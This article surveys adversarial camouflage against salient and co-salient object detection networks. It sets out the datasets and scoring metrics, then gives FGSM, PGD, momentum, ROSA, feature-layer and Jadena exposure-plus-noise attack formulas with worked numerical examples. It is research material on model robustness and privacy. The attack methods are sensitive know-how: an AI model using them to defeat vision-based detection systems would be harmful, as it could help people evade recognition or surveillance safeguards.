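# Adversarial camouflage against salient and co-salient object detection

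## Salient and co-salient object detection, and how attacks on them are measured

Salient object detection (SOD) is the computer vision task of marking, pixel by pixel, the object in an image that stands out most to a viewer. Co-salient object detection (CoSOD) extends the task to a group of images, where a model has to mark the salient object that all the images share. For example, if the same dog appears in every picture in a holiday album, an SOD model marks whatever stands out most in each picture, while a CoSOD model should mark the dog. Programs use the resulting masks to crop pictures, summarise videos, retrieve images and segment objects. Researchers began using deep neural networks in this field in 2015, and the networks soon outperformed older methods.

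Like other neural networks, these models can fail on images that someone has altered on purpose. Adversarial camouflage is a change computed to make a model miss an object that a person can still see. Researchers have studied it for two reasons. Li, Li and Yu (2019), who claim in *ROSA* to have made the first successful attack on SOD models, treat the models' weakness as a fault to repair, because SOD often runs at the start of a larger system and its errors pass to every later stage. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Spot the Chameleon?*, treat camouflage as a way to protect privacy, since people could alter their photographs before sharing them so that CoSOD software cannot pick out what the photographs have in common.

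### What the networks take in and put out

A SOD network takes one colour image I and returns a saliency map S of the same width and height, with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel. Wang, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *Salient Object Detection in the Deep Learning Era*, write this as S = f(I), where f is the network. Each training image has a correct answer, a binary mask G, usually drawn by people, with 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Training adjusts f to reduce the difference between S and G, summed over thousands of images. To get a definite object from the map, a program keeps the pixels above a threshold, such as 0.5.

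A CoSOD network takes a group of images {I₁, …, Iₙ} and returns one map per image. Each map depends on all the images in the group, but it should not depend on their order, which is arbitrary. *Rank-Consistent Set Reasoning for Co-Salient Object Detection* (Xiang, Rossi and Chen, 2026) builds this requirement into its training objective. *Visual Consensus Prompting for Co-Salient Object Detection* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes most CoSOD networks as working in three stages. An encoder turns each image into numerical features. A middle part extracts what the features of the group share, called the consensus, and feeds it back into the features of each image. A prediction head then produces the maps.

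Co-salient object detection needs cues from within each image and from across the group, which *Re-thinking Co-Salient Object Detection* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls "local saliency and global similarity". One group in the paper consists of pictures of bananas, and some of the pictures also contain apples, bottles or a pineapple. A model that used only within-image cues would mark the pineapple too, since it stands out just as much, while one that used only cross-image cues would mark anything that recurs, including a table top under the fruit.

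Fan and colleagues' own model, CoEG-Net, computes an ordinary saliency map for each image in one branch and a "co-attention" map of what recurs in the group in another, then multiplies the two pixel by pixel. A pixel with saliency 0.9 and co-attention 0.1 scores 0.09, so an attacker needs to suppress only one of the two values.

Two comparisons of F-measure (a score from 0 to 1, defined below) show roughly how much each cue contributes.

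- **Removing the within-image cue.** He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TF-SSD*, build a CoSOD system out of two general-purpose vision networks without any further training. One network proposes masks, a filter keeps the six most salient masks in each image, and a selector picks the mask that best matches those in the other images. Without the saliency filter, the F-measure on the CoCA dataset drops from 0.686 to 0.522.
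- **Adding the cross-image cue.** CoEG-Net is an existing SOD network, EGNet, with the co-attention branch added. In Fan and colleagues' tests the addition raises the F-measure from 0.786 to 0.832 on the Cosal2015 dataset and from 0.702 to 0.736 on CoSOD3k.

Language-based systems also divide the task this way. The prompts used to create the training data for *Saliency-R1* (2025), a multimodal language model for both SOD and CoSOD, ask first for the objects in each image and then for the shared one.

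### The datasets

Work on single images often uses three datasets. DUTS has 10,553 training images and 5,019 test images, and most SOD models since 2017 have trained on it. ECSSD has 1,000 images of structurally complex natural scenes. HKU-IS has 4,447 images, typically with several separate objects and a foreground that resembles the background.

Work on image groups mostly uses four others:

- iCoseg has 643 images in 38 groups, and the objects within a group come from the same scene.
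- Cosal2015 has 2,015 images in 50 groups, though *Discriminative Consensus Mining with A Thousand Groups* (2024) points out that most of the images contain only one salient object.
- CoSOD3k has 3,316 images in 160 groups, and the objects in a group share a category but may differ a good deal in texture and setting.
- CoCA has 1,295 images in 80 groups, with several salient objects in each image to act as distractors.

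The choice of dataset affects how an attack result should be interpreted. On iCoseg, the co-attention branch of CoEG-Net adds almost nothing (0.876 against 0.875 for EGNet alone), so a model can do well there without using the other images in the group. An attack that succeeds on iCoseg may therefore have disrupted only the within-image cue. On CoCA, by contrast, models do poorly even without an attack. In the comparison by He and colleagues, the best F-measure is 0.686 on CoCA, against 0.920 on Cosal2015.

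### Neighbouring tasks

Camouflaged object detection (COD) is the task of marking objects that blend into their surroundings, such as a moth on bark. It is in theory the opposite of SOD, but the networks do not separate the two well. In *Rethinking Detecting Salient and Camouflaged Objects in Unconstrained Scenes*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the SOD model ICON on COD10K, a dataset of camouflaged animals and objects. A model that marked only salient objects should get a weighted F-measure of 0 on this dataset, but ICON got 0.6384. COD models made the reverse mistake of marking salient objects in SOD datasets.

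Zhou and colleagues suspect that the training data are partly responsible, since SOD datasets rarely contain camouflaged objects that the model must learn to leave out. A SOD network may still detect an object that blends in to the human eye. An object can also be easy for people to see but missing from the saliency map, which is the premise of adversarial camouflage.

Eye-fixation prediction is an older, related task from psychology. Its models estimate the points where people look, which may be just a face or a hand, whereas SOD marks the entire object up to its boundary.

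Most people use "object detection" to mean bounding-box detection, in which a detector returns rectangles, each with a class label such as "person" and a confidence score. An attacker can remove a box by pushing one score below a threshold, but hiding an object from a SOD network means lowering the saliency values of perhaps thousands of pixels. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) covers the separate, larger literature on attacks against box detectors, and cites work on printed patches that hide people from surveillance cameras. Evidence from box detectors applies to SOD only by analogy.

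### How an attack is computed

An adversarial example is an altered image x′ that makes a model give a wrong answer but is close enough to the original x that a person would still give the same answer. Studies usually define "close" by a perturbation bound, epsilon (ε), which is the most that any pixel value may change on the scale from 0 to 255. A common choice is 16, about 6% of the scale. Li and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong map, from non-targeted attacks, which aim for any wrong map, and they use non-targeted attacks.

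Training changes a network's weights to lower a loss L, a number that grows as the output f(x) departs from the true mask y. Standard attacks keep the weights fixed and instead change the image x to raise L. Both use the gradient of the loss, ∇L. In an attack, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall as each pixel value changes.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

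x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

The sign function reduces each gradient entry to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 16, a value of 120 becomes 136 or 104. The method takes little computation, but the gradient describes the loss accurately only near the original image, so a full-sized step can overshoot.

The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many small steps of length α and recomputes the gradient after each:

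xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₜ), y))), starting from x₀ = x

After each step, the clip function keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same loop, usually started from a random point inside the bound. The formula printed in *ROSA* takes the gradient at the original x in each round, which is presumably a mistake. If the formula were followed literally, every step would go in the same direction and the loop would give the same result as FGSM.

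The momentum version, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g of past gradients, starting from zero, and steps along the sign of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇L(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Dividing each step's gradient by this norm puts all steps on the same scale, so a step with a large gradient cannot dominate the total. The factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. At μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 all past steps count equally. Directions that recur from step to step build up in g because they don't cancel like those that flip back and forth.

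Gao and colleagues use μ = 1, ε = 16, α = 1 and 20 steps. A pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the bound ε after 16 steps, so 20 steps are enough to use the whole permitted change.

All three formulas need the gradient, and therefore the weights, of the network under attack. An attack with access to these is white-box. A black-box attack does without them, usually by computing the change on a different model, called the surrogate. The attack transfers if the change also works on the target. *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation* (2024), for example, computes attacks on a network built on one backbone (PVTv2) and tests them on a COD network built on another (ResNet50).

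Whether an attack is white-box or black-box depends on the target, so the same altered image can be white-box for the network used to compute it and black-box for every other network. Jadena, which Gao and colleagues present as the first attack on CoSOD, does not use a CoSOD network to compute its altered images.

### What "camouflage" covers

In camouflaged object detection (COD), "camouflage" has its natural sense, as with a moth on bark. In the literature on attacks, it also refers to three other things, which require very different capabilities from an attacker.

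The formulas above produce **pixel changes to a file**. These changes look like faint noise, and ε limits their size. The attacker must be able to edit the image after the camera takes it and before the model receives it, which is easy for someone uploading their own photographs and much harder for someone walking past a camera.

**Changes that imitate natural conditions** replace noise with effects a viewer would attribute to the weather or the lens. Gao and colleagues list earlier attacks built on motion blur, vignetting (darkened corners), rain streaks and haze. Their own attack adds adversarial exposure, which smoothly brightens or darkens regions of the image. Pixels in a brightened region can change by far more than 16 levels and still look ordinary, so ε is a poor limit, and researchers constrain smoothness or overall strength instead. Although these changes look natural, an attacker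 normally applies them to an image file too.

These attacks differ from ordinary bad weather because they are optimised against a model. *Concept Guided Co-salient Object Detection* (2024) tests CoSOD models on frost, blur and random noise, and separately on the Jadena attack.

**Patterns printed or painted on an object** are camouflage in the everyday sense. The attacker does not edit the image file, but the pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. Most work on these patterns targets bounding-box detectors.

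### What the scores measure

Most scores are based on pixel counts. After thresholding, each pixel is a true positive (TP, object marked as object), a false positive (FP, background marked as object), a false negative (FN, object left unmarked) or a true negative (TN, background left unmarked).

- **Precision** is TP / (TP + FP), the share of marked pixels that really belong to the object.
- **Recall** is TP / (TP + FN), the share of the object that the model has marked.
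- **F-measure** combines them: F = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall). The field sets β² = 0.3, which gives precision more weight than recall.
- **Average precision (AP)** uses the whole saliency map. Lowering the threshold step by step from 1 to 0 raises recall, and AP is the average of precision along the way, weighted by each gain in recall. It equals the area under the precision-recall curve.
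- **Mean absolute error (MAE)** is the average of |G − S| over all pixels, with no threshold.
- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is TP / (TP + FP + FN), the overlap of the predicted and true masks divided by their combined area.
- **Success rate** is the share of images on which the IoU falls below 0.5.

A successful attack lowers AP and the F-measure and raises MAE and the success rate. Gao and colleagues invert the formula for the success rate, dividing all results by the successful ones, but their reported values lie between 0 and 1 and are clearly the share of results that succeeded. Their tables abbreviate the success rate as S, which other SOD papers use for the S-measure, an unrelated score of structural similarity. They also report BRISQUE, an automatic estimate of image quality (lower is better), to check how much an attack degrades the image.

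Suppose an object covers 2,000 pixels of a 100 by 100 pixel image. After an attack, the model marks 900 pixels of the object and 100 of the background, so TP = 900, FP = 100 and FN = 1,100. The IoU is 900 / 2,100 = 0.43, which is below 0.5, so the attack counts as a success. Yet precision is 0.90, recall is 0.45 and the F-measure is about 0.73. If the map contains only zeros and ones, MAE is 1,200 / 10,000 = 0.12. The table shows this result with two others for the same image.

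| The model marks | IoU | Precision | Recall | F-measure | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 object pixels, 100 background pixels | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| All 2,000 object pixels, 2,100 background pixels | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Nothing | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 0.20 |

All three count equally towards the success rate, though only the blank map hides the object. The map in the middle row covers every pixel of the object but also extends past its edges. MAE is no better guide, since it is slightly higher for this map than for the blank one. It also shrinks with the object, so missing a 200-pixel object entirely would give an MAE of just 0.02. Precision alone would suggest that the attack in the first row had hardly worked. Recall most directly measures whether an object has disappeared, but the attack studies seldom report it on its own.

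The F-measure also depends on the threshold applied to the saliency map. Some papers report it at the best threshold for the whole dataset, and others at an adaptive threshold of twice the map's mean value. Fan and colleagues complain that few papers report which they use. Suppose an attack halves every value in a saliency map. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the object may disappear from the mask. The adaptive threshold also halves, so its mask stays the same. AP doesn't change either, because it depends only on the ranking of the pixels.

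The success rate is above zero even without an attack. Gao and colleagues report that the CoSOD network GICD falls below an IoU of 0.5 on 23.5% of unaltered images from Cosal2015 and 66.8% of those from CoCA. For CBCD, an older method that relies on colour histograms, the figure on unaltered Cosal2015 images is 95.0%, so an attack can raise it by at most 5 percentage points. A success rate of 70% for GICD would therefore be a large effect on Cosal2015 but close to none on CoCA.

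## Experiments with full access to the model

White-box experiments assume that the attacker has the network's weights. Some real attackers do, since many researchers publish them. But the main purpose of the experiments is to find how wrong a saliency map can become, at worst, when the image changes only slightly.

The first results date from the spring of 2019, when Borji, Che and colleagues attacked networks that predict eye fixations (*Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models*). Li and colleagues attacked SOD networks soon afterwards (*ROSA*). Both groups claim to be first, which is true if the two tasks are counted separately. Almost all the networks in the white-box experiments are convolutional and date from 2020 or before, so the figures below are best treated as historical results.

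### How the ROSA attack works

Li and colleagues adapted their attack from one on semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a category to every pixel. The SOD networks they attack give each pixel a "salient" score and a "not salient" score, and the higher score decides the label. At pixel i, the right label has score rᵢ and the wrong label has score wᵢ. The attack tries to make the network mislabel every pixel, in both the object and the background.

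Each round has four steps:

1. Find the set Sₜ of pixels that the network still labels correctly in the current image xₜ. In the first round, the set simply contains every pixel.
2. For each pixel in the set, take the gradient that raises the wrong score and lowers the right one, and add these up: p′ₜ = Σ (∇wᵢ − ∇rᵢ), summed over i in Sₜ.
3. Rescale the total so that its largest entry has size α, the step length: pₜ = α · p′ₜ / ‖p′ₜ‖∞.
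4. Add the result to the image: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + pₜ.

The attack stops when the set is empty, when it has run for a fixed number of rounds, or when any pixel value differs from the original by more than ε.

The sum leaves out pixels that already have the wrong label, so the attack uses its limited perturbation on pixels that are still labeled correctly. A pixel that regains its correct label is included again. Unlike the sign function in FGSM and PGD, the rescaling in step 3 keeps the gradient entries in proportion, so only the pixel value with the largest gradient moves by the full α.

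The attack has no clip function, so it stops for the whole image as soon as one value passes the bound, whereas PGD would keep changing the others. It checks the bound after each step, so that value can exceed ε by up to α.

To illustrate one update, suppose an image has three grey pixels, A, B and C, with values 120, 90 and 60. A and B belong to the object and C to the background. The network currently labels only A and C correctly, so the set contains those two. The right score is higher than the wrong one by 1.5 at A and by 0.7 at C. The first two rows of the table give invented gradients of the wrong score minus the right score, and α is 2.

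| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the label of A | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Gradient for the label of C | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Sum | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Change to the image | −2.0 | +1.6 | +1.2 |

The largest entry of the sum has absolute value 0.5, so the rescaling multiplies every entry by 4. The pixel values become 118, 91.6 and 61.2. FGSM with the same step length would change them by −2, +2 and +2. The value of B changes even though its label is already wrong, because the labels of A and C depend on that value.

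If the gradients stay constant over such a small step, the wrong score gains 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.8 on the right one at A. This exceeds the right score's lead of 1.5, so the label of A flips. At C the wrong score gains only 0.2, because part of the change that favors the wrong label at A favors the right one at C, and the right label keeps a lead of 0.5. In the next round the set contains only C, and the step is +1, +1 and +2. The wrong score gains 0.6 at C, which flips the label, and loses only 0.1 at A, which stays wrong. If B has also stayed wrong, the set is now empty and the attack stops.

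### What the attack did to DSS

Li and colleagues ran the attack with a bound of 25 on DSS, a convolutional SOD network. On HKU-IS, the F-measure fell from 87.50% to 0.74%. The results on three other datasets were similar.

| Dataset | F-measure before | F-measure after | MAE before | MAE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HKU-IS | 87.50% | 0.74% | 0.0436 | 0.7495 |
| ECSSD | 87.69% | 0.90% | 0.0608 | 0.7763 |
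| DUT-OMRON | 76.20% | 0.41% | 0.0547 | 0.8038 |
| MSRA-B | 89.59% | 0.51% | 0.0440 | 0.8021 |

The attack severely degrades the maps, and the MAE of 0.75 must come largely from background that DSS now marks as salient. A blank map would reach that MAE only if the object filled three quarters of the picture, so the numbers do not show that the objects vanished from the maps.

The F-measure is also less informative than it looks. Li and colleagues use the adaptive threshold, which is twice the map's mean. If the mean is above 0.5, the threshold is above 1, so no pixel can pass it and the F-measure is zero. For example, if an object fills a fifth of the picture and the map is entirely white, the paper's formula gives an F-measure of 0 and an MAE of 0.8. These are close to the values in the table, although the map covers the entire object.

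The example images suggest that the attack inverts the saliency maps. In one, at a bound of 30, DSS marks the reverse of the correct mask. A program that crops to the salient region would then lose the object, but the map would still show its outline. The inversion follows from the attacker's aim of making every pixel's label wrong. An attacker who wanted a blank map could include only the object's pixels in the sum, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

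The attack had a much weaker effect in another of their experiments, where the F-measure of DSS on HKU-IS fell from 87.13% to 51.08% with a bound of 20 and networks trained on MSRA-B alone. A difference of five levels in the bound seems unlikely to explain why the F-measure fell to 51% here and to less than 1% in the other experiment. Li and colleagues write that the attacked network was "exactly the same DSS model" as the one used to compute the changes. This may mean the same design with separately trained weights, as in their later test of attack strength, in which case the 51% is not a white-box result.

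They report that the changes are hard to spot at a bound of 20, but curve-like patterns become noticeable at 30. They recommend a bound of about 20, so the 0.74% figure comes from a somewhat stronger attack than the one they recommend.

In their survey of SOD networks, Wang and colleagues adapted Dense Adversary Generation, a segmentation attack of the same kind, to three other networks (SRM, DGRL and PiCANet). All three were vulnerable to the attack but were less affected by random changes to the input. Most of the damage therefore comes from the direction of the change, not from a general sensitivity to noise.

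### Attacking the hidden features

An attack on the saliency map needs gradients through the entire network. Borji and colleagues asked whether an attack could succeed using only the first part of the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a saliency map through a series of hidden layers. Each layer holds a stack of feature maps, which are small grids of numbers that respond to patterns in the image. Early layers respond to edges and texture, and later ones to larger and more meaningful patterns. To change the features in a given layer, an attacker needs the weights of the layers before it but not those after it.

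In the targeted version of the attack, the attacker picks a second image, called the guide, and tries to make the network produce the guide's saliency map for the original image. One of the networks, SalGAN, has a middle layer with 1,024 feature maps of 6 by 8 values. The attack selects 32 of these, evenly spaced, and compares them with the same 32 maps for the guide. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, averaged over the 32 pairs. The attack repeatedly changes the original image to reduce this loss. If the pairs do not match in position, the attack fails. The non-targeted version has no guide and instead pushes the features as far as possible from their original values.

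(The update formula in the paper rescales every gradient entry to a value between 0 and 0.07. Taken literally, each step of the targeted attack could only darken the image, so the actual code presumably kept the signs.)

Borji and colleagues tested twelve variants of five fixation-prediction networks. They scored each predicted map by its correlation with a map of where people had looked, where a score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Without an attack, the networks scored between 0.70 and 0.81. The targeted attack lowered the scores to between 0.27 and 0.42, and the non-targeted attack lowered them to between −0.16 and −0.47. A negative score means the predicted map tends to be high where people did not look, much like the reversed maps from DSS. The targeted scores probably stay positive because people look near the centre of most pictures, so even the fixation maps of two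 unrelated images overlap.

Some variants process the image at two scales, which gave no real protection here, although earlier work on image classification had found the design more robust. The two-scale SalGAN fell from 0.719 to −0.454, and the single-scale one from 0.703 to −0.471.

The choice of layer has two separate effects:

- **Depth affects success.** Deeper layers generally gave better results, while attacks on shallow layers often failed. In one network, GazeGAN, the sixth layer worked well even in comparison with an attack on the output, at the seventeenth. An attacker with roughly the first third of that network could therefore do about as much harm as one with all of it.
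- **The receptive field affects how visible the change is.** The receptive field is the area of the input that influences a single value in a layer. Layers with large receptive fields gave sparser changes, concentrated on fewer pixels, which two measures of image similarity also rated as less visible. Borji and colleagues suggest that such layers can redirect the network to the target region without disturbing smooth background.

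The attack needs only a few feature maps. On the two-scale GazeGAN, using 32 of the 1,024 maps worked about as well as using all of them. The SALICON network needed 64, and the attack was still weaker than with the full set. GazeGAN is more accurate than SALICON on unaltered images, and Borji and colleagues relate the difference between the networks to a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classifiers, though two networks are weak evidence for such a trade-off in saliency models.

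They call their attack "black box with probing" because it uses only part of the network. But it needs the weights and gradients of that part, so *partially white-box* is a better name. Several of the same authors use this term in a later paper, *Adversarial Attack against Deep Saliency Models Powered by Non-Redundant Priors*, for their attack on known networks. All of this work concerns fixation maps. It shows that an attacker can redirect a saliency network through its early layers, but it does not measure how well this removes an object's mask.

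### The choice of attack

Later experiments used PGD instead of the ROSA attack and had far larger effects on newer networks. *LeNo* (Wang, Wan and Tang, 2022) tested three attacks on GateNet, a SOD network from 2020, with a perturbation bound of 20. On ECSSD, ten steps of PGD cut the F-measure from 0.9438 to 0.2741 and raised MAE from 0.0332 to 0.4591. The table gives the F-measures for all three attacks on four other datasets.

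| Dataset | No attack | FGSM | ROSA attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HKU-IS | 0.9432 | 0.7720 | 0.7998 | 0.3127 |
| DUTS | 0.8920 | 0.6503 | 0.7909 | 0.2077 |
| DUT-OMRON | 0.8190 | 0.5808 | 0.6825 | 0.1848 |
| PASCAL-S | 0.8750 | 0.6798 | 0.7480 | 0.2915 |

The ROSA attack, which had reduced DSS's performance to almost nothing, harms GateNet less than a single step of FGSM does. However, the PGD column shows that GateNet is not more robust than DSS.

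The ROSA attack is probably weaker here partly because it moves most pixel values by less than the full step and stops when the first one passes the bound. A smaller step might have made it considerably stronger. Wang, Wan and Tang give step sizes of 0.3 for FGSM, 0.04 for PGD and 0.1 for the ROSA attack. These can hardly be on the scale of 0 to 255, where a change of 0.3 would be lost in rounding. If they refer to pixel values in the usual normalised form, a bound of 20 is about 0.35, and the ROSA attack could pass it and stop after as few as four steps.

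The gap between FGSM and PGD also appears in camouflaged object detection. *ATTACK-COSM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attacked SINet, an early deep network for this task, with a bound of only 8. The attack raised the ordinary training loss, summed over all pixels, using either one step of FGSM or 40 steps of PGD. On the COD10K test images, the weighted F-measure fell from 0.617 to 0.522 with FGSM and to 0.145 with PGD. MAE rose from 0.046 to 0.067 with FGSM and to 0.565 with PGD.

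The PGD attack again worked largely by making SINet mark large areas of background as object, and it often failed to remove the object itself. SINet gives each pixel a raw score, positive for object and negative for background. *ATTACK-COSM* reports typical scores of about 20 on the object and −5 in the background, so the attack must shift a score four times as far to erase an object pixel as to create a false one. SINet fails almost completely by the overall scores, but the attack would be of little use to someone trying to hide an object.

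The same study also used a different loss to change an image so that SINet produced a mask chosen in advance. SINet produced a circle or a square at a random position for a picture of a fish, and the outline of a batfish from another photograph for a picture of a tuna. These cases are closer to hiding, since the network marks the chosen shape instead of the real one. However, the study supports this result only with example images and doesn't report a success rate over a dataset.

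### An untouched depth map

Some SOD networks take a depth map, which records the distance to each point in the scene, along with the colour image. To test whether the depth map helps against attacks, Wang, Wan and Tang applied PGD to the colour image given to one such network, BBSNet, and left the depth map unchanged. The F-measure fell from 0.9074 to 0.3397 on the NJU2K dataset, from 0.8991 to 0.1976 on NLPR, and from 0.8780 to 0.2718 on SIP.

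Clean data from a second sensor is not enough to protect a network. BBSNet merges features from both inputs and was not trained to give depth more weight when the two disagree. An attacker who has the weights can also use the depth map to search for colour changes that outweigh it.

The experiment does not show whether depth helped a little, because it did not include a version of BBSNet without depth. *Adversarial Robustness in RGB-Skeleton Action Recognition* (2024) made that kind of comparison for networks that recognise human actions from video combined with the positions of a person's joints. When an attack altered only the video, the combined network did worse than a network that used the joints alone, even though its joint data was intact.

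A second sensor could still be useful. *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2023) cites earlier findings that robust recognition from depth can make a combined system more robust. A system could also run a separate detector on the depth map and raise an alarm if that detector finds an object missing from the colour result. An attacker who can only edit colours could not influence that detector. The BBSNet experiment tests neither arrangement, and an attack that also altered the depth map would be a different problem.

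### Transformers and SAM-based models

Many recent vision networks use transformers instead of convolutions, and some build on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines whatever object a user indicates with a point or a box. No white-box test on a SOD or CoSOD model of either type appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Context-aware target texture perturbation attack* (2025) lowers the performance of COD networks by up to 40%, but its attack is black-box. The closest earlier work is *A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation*, which computes its changes on a network with a transformer backbone but mainly studies whether they transfer.

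*Adversarial Attacks for Salient Object Detection* (Olague et al., 2024) provides 56,387 images with twelve kinds of attack or noise. The collection is a convenient common test. But a white-box attack has to use the gradients of the network being tested, so on a new network these images can only measure how well the attacks transfer.

Studies of neighbouring tasks disagree about how robust transformers are. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) ran white-box attacks on four transformer-based box detectors and found them vulnerable, as convolutional detectors are. PGD was the most effective of the established attacks. In face recognition, *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) found transformers much more robust than convolutional networks. Part of that advantage may be due to the choice of attack. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection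 Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) report that earlier attacks on box detectors either applied only to convolutional networks or were weak against transformers, and they designed a new attack that works on both. A saliency transformer that withstood an older attack might still fail against one of this kind.

Researchers have tested SAM itself extensively. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou et al., 2025) reports that the first attack used PGD to change the mask for one image and one prompt (the user's point or box). Such attacks lose much of their effect when the prompt changes (*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, 2026). Later attacks therefore aim to work for any prompt, some by targeting only the image encoder, which turns the picture into features before SAM uses the prompt. *Robust SAM* (2025) extends a cross-prompt attack to SAM 2,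 the version for video, and *Vanish into Thin Air* computes a single pattern that misleads SAM 2 on many different images.

The encoder attacks are the most relevant to saliency. Like the feature-space attack of Borji and colleagues, they require only the front part of the network. SAM's weights are public, so an attacker would already have this part of any saliency model that reuses SAM's encoder unchanged. Whether the attack would remove a salient object from the final map depends on the later layers and on how much further training has changed the encoder.

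## How one image is hidden from co-salient object detection

The white-box attacks above change one image for one known network. Hiding an image from co-salient object detection (CoSOD) can be harder, because the person altering it may not know which network will process it or which other images will be in the group. Gao and colleagues define this task as the adversarial co-saliency attack and propose a method for it called Jadena (joint adversarial exposure and noise attack). They first posted the work in 2020, and it appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022.

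### The task

An attacker takes one image Iₖ from a group and replaces it with an altered version I′ₖ. The attack succeeds if the detector's map for I′ₖ no longer marks the object that the group shares. The other images stay as they are. Two conditions make this harder than an attack on a single image:

- **The group can change.** Gao and colleagues call the group "dynamic", because people add photographs to their collections every day. The object should stay hidden when new images arrive.
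- **The detector is unknown.** The same altered image should work against CoSOD software of any design.

Success in this task depends only on the map for the altered image. *CosalPure* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on defending CoSOD, applies Jadena's changes to several images in a group and points out that they may also spoil the maps of the unaltered images. This is plausible, since each map depends on the whole group.

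### The direct attack and its two weaknesses

The obvious approach is to add noise θ to the image and choose the noise with a white-box attack:

maximise J(D(Iₖ + θ, other images)ₖ, Sₖ), subject to ‖θ‖ ≤ ε

Here D is the detector, and the subscript k selects its map for the altered image. Sₖ is the detector's map for the same image before the attack, and J measures how much the two maps differ. Gao and colleagues try both binary cross-entropy (a common training loss for yes-or-no labels) and the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) as J. FGSM and its iterative versions can solve this problem approximately.

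The formula has a small flaw. If the original map Sₖ is already wrong, moving away from it could make the result more accurate, and detectors are often wrong on a difficult dataset such as CoCA. In the experiments, Gao and colleagues ran these attacks against "co-saliency labels", which probably means they used the correct masks instead of Sₖ.

They give two reasons why the direct attack falls short.

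New images can undo the camouflage, and the detector GICD shows how this could happen. GICD, described in *Gradient-Induced Co-Saliency Detection* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2020), runs each image through a classification network to get a feature vector, then adds the vectors to form a consensus vector for the group. For each image, it finds which feature channels contribute most to the similarity between the image and the consensus, and it gives those channels more weight when it draws the map. In a group of dog pictures, a channel that responds to fur would get a high weight.

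Adding a photograph to the group changes the consensus, which changes the weights and the map of every other image. Noise that suppressed the most important channels in the old group may not have suppressed the ones that matter in the new group.

Even without an attack, irrelevant images in a group can be a problem. Wu, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *Co-Salient Object Detection with Uncertainty-aware Group Exchange-Masking* that existing models assume every image in a group is relevant, and become less robust when some are not. Personal photo collections are likely to contain irrelevant images.

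Other detectors work differently. GICD compares vectors from a classifier, GCAGC passes information between images through a graph network, and CBCD compares colour histograms. Noise computed from one detector's gradients therefore won't necessarily mislead another.

Gao and colleagues test how well attacks transfer between detectors, but they never test adding images to a group after computing the attack, so they support their claim about growing groups only by argument.

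### Exposure times image plus noise

Jadena changes each pixel in two ways:

I′ₖ = θₑ · Iₖ + θₙ

The attack multiplies the pixel value by the exposure θₑ, then adds the noise θₙ. For example, a value of 120 with an exposure of 1.25 and noise of −10 becomes 140.

Gao and colleagues include exposure because it affects an object's contrast with the rest of the image, and saliency depends on that contrast. Uneven exposure is also common in ordinary photographs. An exposure of 1.25 turns a pixel value of 200 into 250, but a value of 20 into only 25. If neighbouring pixels have almost the same exposure, the ratios between them hardly change, so the texture survives and the region just looks more brightly lit.

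The attack could choose a separate exposure for every pixel, but the result would look like speckle. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, demonstrate this with a closely related attack. A bias field is a gradual unevenness in the brightness of a medical image, similar to uneven lighting in a photograph. When Tian and colleagues let their attack adjust the field freely at every pixel, it fooled the X-ray classifier, but the field looked like noise. They then described the field with a polynomial instead, and Jadena uses the same kind of formula for exposure:

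log θₑ = Σ aᵢⱼ · (x + u)ⁱ · (y + v)ʲ, summed over all i and j from 0 upwards with i + j ≤ 10

The pixel's position is (x, y). The coefficients aᵢⱼ are the same for the whole image, while the offsets u and v can differ from pixel to pixel. Using the logarithm keeps the exposure positive whatever the coefficients are. It also makes the exposure exactly 1 everywhere when all the coefficients are zero, which leaves the image unchanged.

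A polynomial of degree D has (D + 1)(D + 2)/2 coefficients, one for each term with i + j ≤ D, so degree 10 gives 66. These 66 coefficients cannot separately control all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. A lower degree gives smoother exposure. With degree 1, the log exposure can only rise or fall steadily across the picture, while degree 10 allows several lighter and darker patches.

Each offset slightly shifts the position at which the polynomial is evaluated. Suppose x runs from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and the log exposure is −0.4 + 0.8x. The exposure is 0.67 at the left edge, 1 in the middle and 1.49 at the right edge, so a middle pixel with a value of 100 stays at 100. An offset of u = 0.1 raises that pixel's exposure to 1.08 and its value to 108. The attack can therefore use offsets to distort the exposure pattern locally, for example near the edge of an object.

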